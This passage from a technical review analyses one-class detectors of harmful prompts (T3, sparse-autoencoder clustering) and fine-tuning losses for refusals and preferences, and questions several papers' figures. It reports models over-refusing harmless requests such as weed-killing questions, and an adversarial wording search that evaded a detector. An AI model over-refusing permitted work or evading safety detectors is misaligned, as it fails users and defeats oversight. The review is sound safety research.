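The first term is the model's ordinary task on normal examples x with labels y, and the second is a penalty on outliers x′. If the task is to sort pharmacy messages into four topics, the penalty pushes the model to give each topic a 25% probability for an outlier. A message then counts as anomalous if no topic gets a high probability.

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* reports that training against outliers also helps models detect kinds of anomaly absent from the training data. Image generators trained only on normal data, in this case the small photographs of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, can assign higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs. Training against outliers reduced this problem.

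*Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) introduced Deep SAD, which adds known anomalies to Deep SVDD. The loss for an unlabeled example is still ‖φ(x) − c‖², its squared distance from the center c, but the loss for a labeled anomaly is the inverse of that distance. An anomaly at a squared distance of 0.1 has a loss of 10, and one at 5 has a loss of 0.2, so training pushes anomalies away from the center. Without any labels, the method is the same as Deep SVDD. Unlike most classifiers, it doesn't assume that anomalies resemble one another, so it suits a set of violations that have little in common.

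Ganguly and colleagues object that artificial outliers require somebody to anticipate the threats. The criticism is fair for outliers written to imitate particular attacks, but less so for outlier exposure with a broad collection of text. However, most of a broad collection would be harmless, so a detector trained on it to enforce a prohibition would learn to treat unfamiliar harmless text as suspicious.

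### Trust The Typical

The method of Ganguly and colleagues, Trust The Typical (T3), uses no harmful text in training. It starts with about 40,000 safe prompts from public collections of instructions and assistant conversations, and three encoders convert each prompt into a point. T3 then draws a ball around each of these reference points, just large enough to reach its k nearest neighbors in the reference set. It also draws a ball around each prompt under test, just large enough to reach its k nearest neighbors among the other prompts under test. For each encoder, it calculates four statistics:

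- Precision is 1 if the tested prompt lies inside any reference ball, and 0 otherwise.
- Density measures how many reference balls contain the tested prompt.
- Recall is the share of reference prompts that lie inside the tested prompt's own ball.
- Coverage is 1 if that ball contains at least one reference prompt, and 0 otherwise.

Each prompt therefore gets 12 numbers. T3 fits either a one-class SVM or a Gaussian mixture (a sum of bell-shaped distributions) to the numbers from safe prompts. It then flags prompts whose numbers would be unlikely for a safe prompt.

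Ganguly and colleagues compared T3 with specialized safety models, including the supervised detectors PolyGuard and DuoGuard, and with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity scorer. The table gives the published false positive rates (lower is better) on six collections of toxic or hateful text. The T3 figures are for its one-class SVM version.

| Harmful text from | T3 | Perspective API | PolyGuard | DuoGuard |
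|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 51.7% | 53.2% | 75.2% |
| Davidson | 3.5% | 10.7% | 22.2% | 61.7% |
| HatEval | 4.1% | 40.7% | 25.9% | 81.2% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 16.7% | 51.1% | 53.8% | 91.1% |
| Civil Comments | 17.2% | 14.1% | 54.5% | 67.4% |
| HASOC | 18.6% | 40.6% | 52.1% | 82.3% |

T3 has the lowest rate on five of the six collections. Ganguly and colleagues report a 37-fold improvement over the best alternative on OffensEval, but they compare T3 with DuoGuard. Against Perspective API, which did better than DuoGuard, the improvement is about 26-fold, and on Davidson it is threefold. The scoring method made some other rivals look worse than they should have. For example, it converted the verdicts of the guard model LlamaGuard into a few fixed scores, which gave a rate of 100% on every collection. Using the model's output probabilities instead lowered this to between 49%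 and 83%.

The published rates probably don't measure false alarms. Ganguly and colleagues define them as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. But in one of their smaller tests, with 250 safe prompts and 46 harmful ones, the rate is 4.35%, which matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. In another, with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones, the rate is 22.17%, which matches 133 out of 600 but no whole number out of 1,500. The calculation seems to have treated safe prompts as the positives, the swap described at the start of this report. If so, every method in the table flagged 5% of safe prompts, and the percentages are the shares of harmful text that each one missed. T3 would still outperform the other detectors, but at catching harmful text rather than at avoiding false alarms.

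### Harm or just a different source

A more serious problem is that the safe and harmful items came from different sources. The safe test items were instructions and questions to an assistant, whereas OffensEval, HatEval and Davidson consist of social media posts. A detector would score very well just by recognizing tweets, even if it couldn't distinguish offensive ones from harmless ones. Those collections also include inoffensive posts, and testing on them would have shown whether T3 classifies harmless tweets as safe.

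Ganguly and colleagues prove that some of their statistics shift when the tested prompts come from a different distribution than the reference prompts. But the proofs apply to any difference, including one of format or topic, so they don't establish that T3 detects harm. T3's AUROC of over 0.99 on harmful requests about computer code and human resources could also reflect a difference in topic, because the comparison was again with general safe prompts. Similarly, T3's AUROC stayed close to 0.98 across 14 languages, but this could reflect a difference in language. Ganguly and colleagues describe the safe training text as English, so flagging everything in French would count as a success there. On another collection, WildGuardMix, they counted a prompt as harmful if it was labeled harmful or written in an adversarial style, so a detector that passed a harmless prompt in that style was marked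 wrong.

T3 may also benefit from being tested on many harmful prompts at once, because recall and coverage depend on the other prompts being tested. A hateful tweet tested alongside thousands of similar tweets has close neighbors, so its ball is small and unlikely to contain a safe reference prompt. Among ordinary requests, the same tweet would have a much larger ball. Using only precision and density, which don't depend on the other tested prompts, Ganguly and colleagues reported rates of 21% to 35% on four collections. With all four statistics, the rates were 0.1% to 1.6%. Most of the advantage therefore comes from recall and coverage, which are likely to be weakest when harmful prompts are rare.

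With larger encoders, T3's rates on the six toxicity collections rose to between 13% and 46% but remained well below those of the other one-class methods.

### Borderline harmless prompts

T3's results on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, are more convincing. Both the safe and the toxic test prompts came from this benchmark, so a difference in source explains less of the result. Ganguly and colleagues trained T3 on 3,500 of OR-Bench's safe prompts and tested it on another 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. The Gaussian mixture version had a published rate of 22.2%, compared with 43.5% for DuoGuard, 53.2% for PolyGuard and at least 68.8% for the other one-class methods. LlamaGuard did better than T3, at 14.8%.

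If these rates are shares of missed harm, T3 caught about 78% of the toxic prompts while flagging only 5% of the borderline harmless ones. That is a good result for a detector trained without examples of violations, on prompts chosen to provoke over-refusal. T3 was trained on OR-Bench's own safe prompts, an advantage that DuoGuard and PolyGuard lacked, but a developer could gain the same advantage by collecting harmless requests that a detector is likely to flag by mistake. The experiment is therefore evidence that compliance examples are particularly useful near the boundary between harmless and harmful requests.

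T3 also needs little data. In the mixed-source tests, its AUROC was already around 0.90 with 1,000 safe examples, although those tests share the weaknesses described above.

### Comparison with a supervised probe

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen and colleagues did more to match the sources of their safe and harmful text. They pooled about 206,000 safe examples from general material, such as math problems and code, and from the harmless parts of the benchmarks that supplied the harmful text. The harmful text covered requests for harmful content, hateful language and adversarially modified requests. For each example, they recorded a language model's internal activity at the end of its response.

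One of their one-class detectors works in five steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to re-express the activity using as few active features as possible, converts it into 16,384 features, of which typically only a few dozen to a few hundred are active.
2. The detector groups the safe examples into between 50 and 200 clusters.
3. It keeps only the features that are most often active in safe text, between 25 and 400 of them depending on the model.
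4. It assigns a new example to the cluster with the nearest center.
5. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the example and that center over the kept features.

The clusters let the detector treat a math answer and a cooking tip as two different kinds of normal text, whereas a single average would fall between them. Chen and colleagues compared this detector, a variant of it that learns which features to keep in each cluster, and five established one-class methods against a linear probe, which is a simple supervised classifier. The table shows the best one-class result for each measure, so a model's two one-class figures may come from different methods.

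| Model | AUROC: best one-class | AUROC: probe | Harm caught at 5% false alarms: best one-class | Harm caught at 5% false alarms: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.993 | 69.4% | 96.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.937 | 0.972 | 45.7% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.942 | 0.993 | 63.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.925 | 0.990 | 72.5% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.904 | 0.983 | 64.2% | 94.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.794 | 0.982 | 35.9% | 87.6% |

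On the five larger models, the AUROC gap was roughly 0.04 to 0.08, but at a 5% false-alarm rate the probe caught 22 to 45 percentage points more of the harmful text. Both gaps were larger on the smallest model. Deep SVDD performed poorly on every model, with AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.67, and on three models it ranked harmful text as safer than safe text more than half the time.

The comparison favors the probe in one way, because its training labels covered the kinds of harm it was tested on. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that similar probes were over 98% accurate on familiar data but lost 15 to 99 percentage points of accuracy on unfamiliar data.

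The comparison favors the one-class methods in one respect, because Chen and colleagues chose each method's settings by AUROC, which requires labeled harmful text to calculate. Scores depended heavily on these settings. On Ministral 8B, the five-step detector scored 0.914 with 50 clusters, but 0.767 with 25 and 0.768 with 100. On Qwen3 8B with 100 clusters, keeping 50 features gave an AUROC of 0.378, and keeping 200 gave 0.915. A developer who had only safe text would have no obvious way to find the better settings, so the gap between the two kinds of detector could be considerably larger in practice.

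### Unfamiliar harmless text

In the tests above, the harmless items came from the same sources as the training data. Chen and colleagues also tested benign shift, which is harmless input of a kind absent from training. They added about 10,000 sentence-completion items and 44,000 examples of ordinary requests for help, and counted all of them as safe. The five-step detector's AUROC then ranged from 0.27 to 0.75, depending on the model. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, meaning the detector tended to score harmful text as safer than harmless text. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar harmless text, the detector flagged 12% to 92% of the new harmless text.

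The new harmless text may not explain the whole decline. The earlier test gave the three categories equal weight, but this one pooled all the harmful items, so a large category that was hard to detect counted for more. At the same 5% threshold on familiar text, the detector caught between 0% and 29.5% of the pooled harmful items.

Chen and colleagues then calibrated the detector on a small labeled sample. Multiplying every score by one positive number and adding another would leave the ranking, and therefore AUROC, unchanged. They instead gave each cluster c its own adjustment,

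g(x) = a_c s(x) + b_c,

where s(x) is the original score and a logistic regression on the labeled sample sets a_c and b_c. If a cluster has few labeled examples, its adjustment stays close to one fitted to all the clusters together.

Suppose unfamiliar recipes form one cluster with scores around 80, and harmful messages form another with scores around 60. No single threshold can flag the messages without flagging the recipes, but subtracting 40 from every score in the recipes' cluster puts the recipes below the messages. The real clusters suited this correction. Half of all the harmful text fell in two to nine clusters, half of the new harmless text fell in one to three, and these two sets of clusters never overlapped on any model.

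With 1% of the harmful text and 1% of the new harmless text as labeled examples, the detector's AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.986, slightly above the supervised probe's on four of the six models. The detector now flagged at most 4.1% of the new harmless text and caught 68% to 98% of the harmful text.

The improvement is impressive, but the calibrated detector now relies on examples of violations. The harmful pool held about 314,000 items, so 1% is roughly 3,100 labeled violations. Calibration helped even with about ten labeled examples of each kind, giving an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.89. The tests used the same two kinds of new harmless text that supplied the calibration examples, so they don't show how the detector would handle a third kind.

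Chen and colleagues advise against using one-class methods as standalone replacements for supervised ones. They worry that operators tired of false alarms will loosen the threshold and let more harmful text through.

### What the rates mean when harm is rare

Most benchmarks contain a far higher proportion of harmful text than ordinary traffic does. Suppose a service receives 100,000 inputs, 100 of them harmful. A 5% false-alarm rate on the other 99,900 produces 4,995 false alarms, whichever detector the service uses. At the detection rates for Ministral 8B, the best one-class method would catch about 69 of the 100 harmful inputs, and the supervised probe would catch about 96.

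| | Best one-class method | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs caught | 69 | 96 |
| Harmful inputs missed | 31 | 4 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 4,995 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 1.4% | 1.9% |

The probe misses about an eighth as many harmful inputs, but nearly all of its alarms are still false. For half of its alarms to be correct, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% while still catching the same 96 harmful inputs. It wouldn't be reasonable to block everything either detector flags in this setting, but either could serve as a first filter if the service can run a slower check on the roughly 5,000 flagged inputs. Ganguly and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement where T3 screens out unusual prompts and a reasoning model examines those near the boundary.

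Benign shift, in which the harmless inputs include a new kind of text, makes the problem worse. Before calibration, the five-step detector on Ministral 8B flagged 73% of the new harmless text. If such text made up a tenth of the harmless inputs, the number of false alarms would rise to about 11,800.

A much larger share of alarms is correct where harm is common. If 10,000 of the 100,000 inputs were harmful, about 61% of the one-class method's alarms and 68% of the probe's would be correct. A one-class detector is therefore easier to justify for a channel that already attracts abuse than for a general assistant.

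### Harm in ordinary language

Ganguly and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts must depart from the patterns of natural language to work. This is plausible for strings of slurs or garbled text, but someone can ask for a neighbor's medical records in an ordinary sentence.

T3 did much worse on collections of such requests. On BeaverTails, which contains requests for harmful content, its two versions scored AUROCs of 0.728 and 0.608, compared with 0.853 for DuoGuard. On the plainly worded prompts of XSTest, they scored 0.679 and 0.580, compared with 0.842. If the published rates of 78% to 88% are the shares of harmful requests missed, T3 caught only about 12% to 22% of these requests while flagging 5% of safe prompts.

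The plain Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 0.22 to 0.27 on four of six collections of harmful requests, including BeaverTails and XSTest, so the harmful requests in those four were usually closer to the average safe prompt than safe prompts were. This resembles the image models that assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to their own training photographs. Safe prompts cover a wide range of subjects, and a short, direct question is close to the middle of that range even if its purpose is harmful.

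Some evidence supports T3. It reached an AUROC of about 0.96 or higher on AdvBench, a collection of direct harmful instructions, although many of these are near-duplicates, which helps the two statistics that depend on other test prompts. It also reached 0.98 on 46 harmful requests rewritten as innocent questions from a student. The right comparison would have been harmless questions from students, but the safe prompts came from a general instruction collection, so T3 may have detected the student style rather than the harm.

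Ganguly and colleagues also used pairs of responses that people had compared, treating the preferred response as safe and the rejected one as harmful. Every method performed at chance. They attribute this to overlap between the two sets, since the preferred responses contained a lot of profanity. But people can reject a response for being unhelpful or badly written, so this result is weak evidence of how well the methods detect harm.

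Chen and colleagues looked inside the language models for differences between harmful and safe text. Within a cluster, the two activated almost the same features, with a median overlap of at least 94% on every model, so the detector had to rely on how strongly the features were active. Harmful text can therefore be detectable without containing anything foreign to safe text, but the detector has less information to use.

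Chen and colleagues also tested the five-step detector against a method that searches for wording that makes a model fulfill a harmful request. The method succeeded on 49 of 50 requests with one model and 47 of 50 with another. The detector flagged none of them, even though the search was not designed to evade it. They therefore claim only that their approach can detect new kinds of harm from people who aren't adapting to the defenses.

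## Fine-tuning experiments on language models

A detector only has to score a harmful text, but a language model has to write something else in its place. Developers can train it to do this through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. They can provide good answers or refusals to copy, bad answers to avoid, or pairs of answers with the better one marked. These signals have very different effects on the probability of a forbidden answer, and many experiments that compare them also change the data.

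### Four signals and their losses

A language model assigns each possible answer y to a request x a probability π(y|x), the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or parts of words). Training adjusts the model to lower a number called the loss.

The loss for imitation is

−log π(y|x),

which falls as the example answer becomes more likely. Developers use the same formula for helpful answers and for refusals. The data contain no bad answers, so a bad answer to the same request becomes less likely only because the example answer takes up more of the total probability.

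A penalty on a bad answer y⁻ reverses the sign, so the loss is log π(y⁻|x). This loss has no minimum. Halving the bad answer's probability lowers the loss by 0.69 whether it was 0.2 or 0.0002, so training never has a reason to stop. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, use a bounded version called negative preference optimization,

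(2/β) log[1 + (π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))^β],

where π_ref is the model before this training and β is a setting, often 0.1. This loss approaches zero as the bad answer disappears.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs, with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to the same request. Its loss is

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Only the difference between the two terms in the square brackets matters.

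Suppose someone asks the pharmacy's assistant what medication a neighbor is taking. The training data contain one refusal and one recorded leak. The table shows the probabilities of four kinds of reply before training and under three possible outcomes of training, with the loss for each signal (β = 0.1).

| | Before | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
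| The recorded leak | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| The same leak in other words | 0.59 | 0.182 | 0.9698 | 0.01 |
| Gibberish | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9698 |
| Loss, imitating the refusal | 1.61 | 0.22 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| Loss, penalty on the leak | −1.61 | −4.83 | −8.52 | −8.52 |
| Loss, pair | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Of the three losses, only the imitation loss is lowest for outcome A, in which the assistant usually refuses. The penalty is lower for B and C than for A, and it is the same whether the assistant leaks the record in other words or produces gibberish. The pair loss is the same for all three outcomes, because in each one the refusal is 100 times as likely as the recorded leak.

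Outcome C can happen because a model uses the same parameters for all its sentences. Suppose the recorded leak is "She takes lithium", and its three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, giving the sentence a probability of 0.2. Training could lower this to 0.0002 by dividing the probability of "lithium" by 1,000, or by dividing all three probabilities by 10. The loss is the same either way, but the second way also makes harmless sentences that begin with "She takes" less likely.

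### Helpful answers alone

Fine-tuning on helpful answers to ordinary requests is the compliance-only case. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA, an early open model, on 20,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca collection. They read the model's answers to 50 malicious instructions and judged 44 unsafe. This isn't surprising, because none of the 20,000 examples shows the assistant refusing a request.

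Bianchi and colleagues then added between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers, most of them refusals. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. They summarize the useful amount as a few hundred examples, or about 3% of the data. Scores on standard ability tests hardly changed. But the model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "How can I kill weeds?" They suggest that the data held too few examples near the boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

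Models trained on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") fulfilled harmful instructions ("Write a guide to breaking into a house") more often than models trained on instructions did.

These were small models from the early days of chat assistants. The broad result, that training on a few hundred refusals has a large effect and training on too many causes over-refusal, has held up. Later studies have mostly examined what models learn from the refusals.

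### Refusals without the requests

It seems obvious that a model needs both halves of a refusal example. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, removed the requests. Their loss is ordinary imitation of the reply, but the model sees only the earlier words of that reply,

−Σ_t log π(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1)).

Researchers trained language models on replies alone, without the requests, mixing 100 to 500 refusals into about 1,000 general answers. They then tested the models on harmful requests in the usual way. The models' refusal rates approached those of models trained on pairs of requests and replies, and over-refusal was about the same. Training on replies alone also produced usable assistants. When people compared Llama-3.1-8B trained on replies alone with the version trained on pairs, they judged 72% to 82% of the comparisons on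 ordinary requests to be ties.

An and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model can already process instructions, so fine-tuning mainly has to teach it what kind of reply to give. This would explain why a few hundred refusals can have a large effect. But the result doesn't show that a model can learn a prohibition without reference to violations, because the refusals in the data included the policy behind them. A refusal such as "I can't share another patient's medicines" describes the forbidden act even if nobody asked for it. The method would also probably work less well for an obscure rule, such as the end of privacy protection fifty years after a patient's death, than for rules against familiar crimes.

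### Surface cues in refusal examples

A harmful request usually contains a lot of harmless wording, and training can teach a model to associate refusal with that wording too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) isolated the harmless wording by having GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep everything else. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one and retrieve documents legally.

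A Llama 3 model with its usual safeguards removed refused 3.6% of the sanitized requests before training and 71.4% after training on a mixture of refusals and ordinary answers. Xue and colleagues also rewrote the requests in three steps, each further from the original wording, and the refusal rate fell to 70.6%, 64.3% and 45.4%. When they trained the model on refusals alone, it refused between 96% and 100% of requests at every level, but this is weak evidence about cues because nothing in that training rewarded answering.

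To fix this, they replaced about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 harmless examples built from the sanitized requests. The table gives results for the same Llama 3 model.

| | Before training | With 22,000 Alpaca examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused grade-school math problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refused database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Refused harmless OR-Bench prompts | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
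| Fulfilled harmful SORRY-Bench requests | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples clearly worked better, though with some loss of safety. Every refusal rate in the table is above the rate before training, which contradicts Xue and colleagues' statement that the matched examples brought over-refusal below its starting level. The middle column is also suspicious, because a model trained on 22,000 ordinary answers shouldn't refuse nearly every math problem, and Bianchi and colleagues saw nothing like it with a similar mixture. The balance between the two parts of the loss, or the starting model, may have made the Alpaca version unusually weak. The comparison changes both the number and content of the harmless examples, although the improvement is more impressive because there were fewer matched examples.

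In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) studied the reply in each training example. They split each reply into a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a reason, such as an explanation that the act is illegal and could hurt somebody. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the replies. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, on two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and two sets of harmful requests.

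| Safety replies in training | Answered XSTest lookalikes | Answered OKTest lookalikes | Fulfilled AdvBench requests | Fulfilled MaliciousInstruct requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock sentence alone | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then reason | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |
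| Reason, then stock sentence | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Reason alone | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason alone, naming the requested act | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

Dropping the stock sentence raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered, despite their resemblance to harmful ones, from 39% to 71%. Safety was comparable, although the model fulfilled 6% of one set of harmful requests instead of 2%. On four collections that include adversarial wording, the averages were 20% and 21%, with the reasons alone doing slightly better.

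The friendly greeting is the most revealing row because it contains no refusal, yet it did almost as much harm as the stock sentence. The cause seems to be the fixed opening. The model generates its first words before it has written anything about the request, so if every safety reply starts the same way, a single alarming word can be enough to trigger that opening. The rest of the reply then follows the pattern of the safety examples.

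To test this directly, Kim and Kim restored the stock sentence only in the roughly 51 training replies to requests that contained a chosen word. With "shoot" as the word, the model answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, compared with 88% for the model trained on reasons alone. With "steal", the share fell from 64% to 52%. The effect wasn't always specific to the chosen word. The share of harmless "money" requests that the model answered fell from 60% to 42% when the chosen word was "drug", "kill", "steal" or "shoot", and to 36% when it was "money".

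*Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned 15 pretrained models on 1,800 general examples and 200 safety examples, with and without a reason placed before each refusal. Llama-2-70B answered 96% of XSTest's harmless requests that resemble harmful ones when trained with reasons from GPT-4, compared with 64% without reasons. Both versions fulfilled 0% of one set of harmful requests and 1% of another. This fits the row in Kim and Kim's table where the stock sentence comes last. Both studies suggest that refusal examples need not cause as much over-refusal as they did in 2023, even with the same harmful requests.

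### Judging the answer instead of the request

All of these refusal examples still teach the model to decide which requests to refuse. That is difficult when the same request could come from a student or a criminal. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 based on whether its answers were safe.

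The model first imitates example answers that take one of three forms: a full answer, a limited answer without the dangerous details, or a refusal that suggests alternatives. It then writes its own answers during reinforcement learning, and a grader gives each one a reward of

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety under OpenAI's policy, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks how car thieves operate. A step-by-step guide might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a broad overview with advice on protecting a car 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The policy allows such overviews.

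This kind of training uses violations, but nobody has to collect them in advance, because the model writes some unsafe answers itself and receives a low reward for them. Unlike a hard constraint, the formula also permits trade-offs. An answer with slightly too much detail might have h = 0.9 and s = 0.5, so its reward of 0.45 would be higher than the bare refusal's.

OpenAI ran a controlled experiment comparing a safe-completion model with a refusal-trained model that differed only in its safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%, and the rest were ties. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe answers. However, it scored slightly lower on safety in automated grading of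 responses to openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing.

Yuan and colleagues also compare o3 with GPT-5. Graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers to prompts about biological risks as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. That difference is much harder to interpret because the models also differ in design, training data and abilities. In the controlled pair, the two methods were equally safe on those prompts, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale.

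### Bad answers alone

People often agree more easily on which answers are bad than on which are good. In many preference datasets, the preferred answers are also partly toxic, so a model trained to imitate them learns some of the toxicity. Duan, Yi and colleagues (*Negating Negatives*, 2024) therefore tried to train a model with human labels on bad answers only.

A penalty alone would leave the model without anything to write instead. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D²O), has the model generate K answers of its own to each request and uses them as anchors. Its loss is

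−log σ((β/K) Σ_i log(π(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x)) − α log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))),

where y_1 to y_K are the model's own answers. It resembles the DPO loss, but the average over the anchors takes the place of the single preferred answer. If one of the 11 anchors is harmful, the other ten dilute its effect.

Duan and colleagues tested it on Alpaca-7B, a model fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset, with about 14,000 requests. An automated grader assigned the harmfulness scores, where lower is better. GPT-4 judged wins against the original model, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

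| Training signal | Harmfulness | Wins | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.36 | – | 38.6 |
| Imitating human-preferred answers | −0.35 | 35.1% | 33.2 |
| Plain penalty on bad answers | 1.21 | 20.1% | 38.6 |
| Bounded penalty on bad answers | −0.91 | 34.3% | not given |
| DPO on human-labeled pairs | −1.02 | 32.4% | 38.6 |
| Imitating self-generated answers | −1.44 | 40.7% | 27.0 |
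| DPO, self-generated against bad answers | −2.97 | 52.4% | 38.6 |
| D²O, self-generated against bad answers | −4.27 | 61.8% | 38.7 |

The first three training rows and the row for human-labeled pairs use the same collection, so they allow a nearly direct comparison of good-only, bad-only and paired data. Training on the pairs gave the best harmfulness result, but the pairs contain twice as many answers as either half. The bounded penalty came close to that result without using any good answers, so the human-preferred answers added very little in this experiment.

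Training with the plain penalty seems to have had little effect on Duan and colleagues' model, since its knowledge score was unchanged and its harmfulness was almost the same as before. They describe the result as catastrophic unlearning, but these scores don't support that description. Zhao and colleagues report clearer damage in their own experiments, where plain penalties significantly harmed the models' performance.

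D²O beat every alternative on harmfulness and win rate. The fairest comparison is with DPO on the same self-generated and bad answers, where only the loss changes. The other comparisons change more than one thing, including the one Duan and colleagues use to argue that human labels on bad answers matter most. In that comparison, DPO scored −2.97 with those labels and self-generated answers, and −0.73 on pairs labeled by GPT-3.5. But the first version trained on 168,000 responses and the second on 28,000, and their good answers came from different sources.

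It's also debatable whether D²O learns from bad answers alone. The model wrote most of the anchors under instructions that included moral guidance, which made them safer than its ordinary answers. Without those instructions, harmfulness was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.36. The anchors are in effect compliance examples that no human had to label. The bad answers still seem to add something, since imitating the self-generated answers alone reduced harmfulness only to −1.44, although that method also used a different loss.

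In a test on another model, Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o to select better anchors. The harmfulness score hardly changed (from −15.13 to −15.35), but a separate helpfulness score rose from −2.16 to 0.78. This suggests that training on bad answers mainly reduces harm, while training on good answers mainly keeps the model useful.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), a position paper, goes further and argues that negative signals are structurally better because prohibitions are discrete and finite while preferences are inexhaustible. However, some of its evidence doesn't isolate negative signals. D²O depends on its anchors, and Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, another of the paper's examples, learns from answers labeled good as well as bad. The learning theory described earlier also gives neither kind of example a general advantage, since which one works better depends on which side of the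 boundary is simpler.

### When the gap widens and both answers fade

The pair loss in the pharmacy example was the same when refusals became rare. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Unintentional Unalignment* that training on preference pairs can make the preferred answer rare in practice, even with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained small models to prefer "No" to "Never" in reply to a statement. In one model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

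This happens because a model scores words using a list of numbers for each one, and training on a pair moves the model's internal state in the direction of the preferred word minus the rejected one. Suppose "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−2, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1), where the first number stands for agreement. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is (1, 1). Moving the state by that amount changes each word's score by the sum of its two numbers, which is −2 for "Never", 0 for "No" and +2 for "Yes". "Yes" gains the most because the subtraction removes part of the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share.

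The effect can undo existing safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They then measured how similar the two answers in each pair looked to the model, with

⟨h(y⁺), h(y⁻)⟩ − ‖h(y⁺)‖²,

where h(y) is the sum of the model's internal states as it processes answer y. Removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented the drop in refusals, and did so more effectively than adding an imitation term to the loss.

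*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyzes the same weakness and adds the opposite case, in which training makes both the safe and the unsafe answer more likely.

These results need not conflict with the advice to use contrast pairs that differ in a single fact, because those pairs hold two situations that call for different behavior, whereas a DPO pair holds two answers to the same request. *HPS* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) conflicts with the results more directly. It recommends putting extra weight on rejected answers that are close to the preferred one, because those are the hardest to tell apart. But it measures closeness by a quality score rather than by the model's internal states, so both could be right. Its main evidence is that the gap between the best answer and its closest rival widened by 89% on average compared with other methods. *HPS* takes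 this as a sign of fewer harmful answers, but outcome B in the pharmacy example shows that an assistant can have a wide gap and still leak almost always.

Zhao and colleagues also point out that DPO can almost stop training on a pair while the refusal is still unlikely. The strength of an update is σ(−βd), where d is how much the log-probability gap between the refusal and the bad answer has grown since training began. With β at 0.1 and d at 50, which a long answer can easily reach, the strength is below 1% of its maximum. Their alternative adds the imitation loss for the refusal to the bounded penalty on the bad answer, so that each answer has its own target. They report that models trained this way resist adversarial requests better than models trained with imitation, the penalty or DPO alone. They ran these baselines both with and without one of their changes to the data.

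### Pairs compared with imitation

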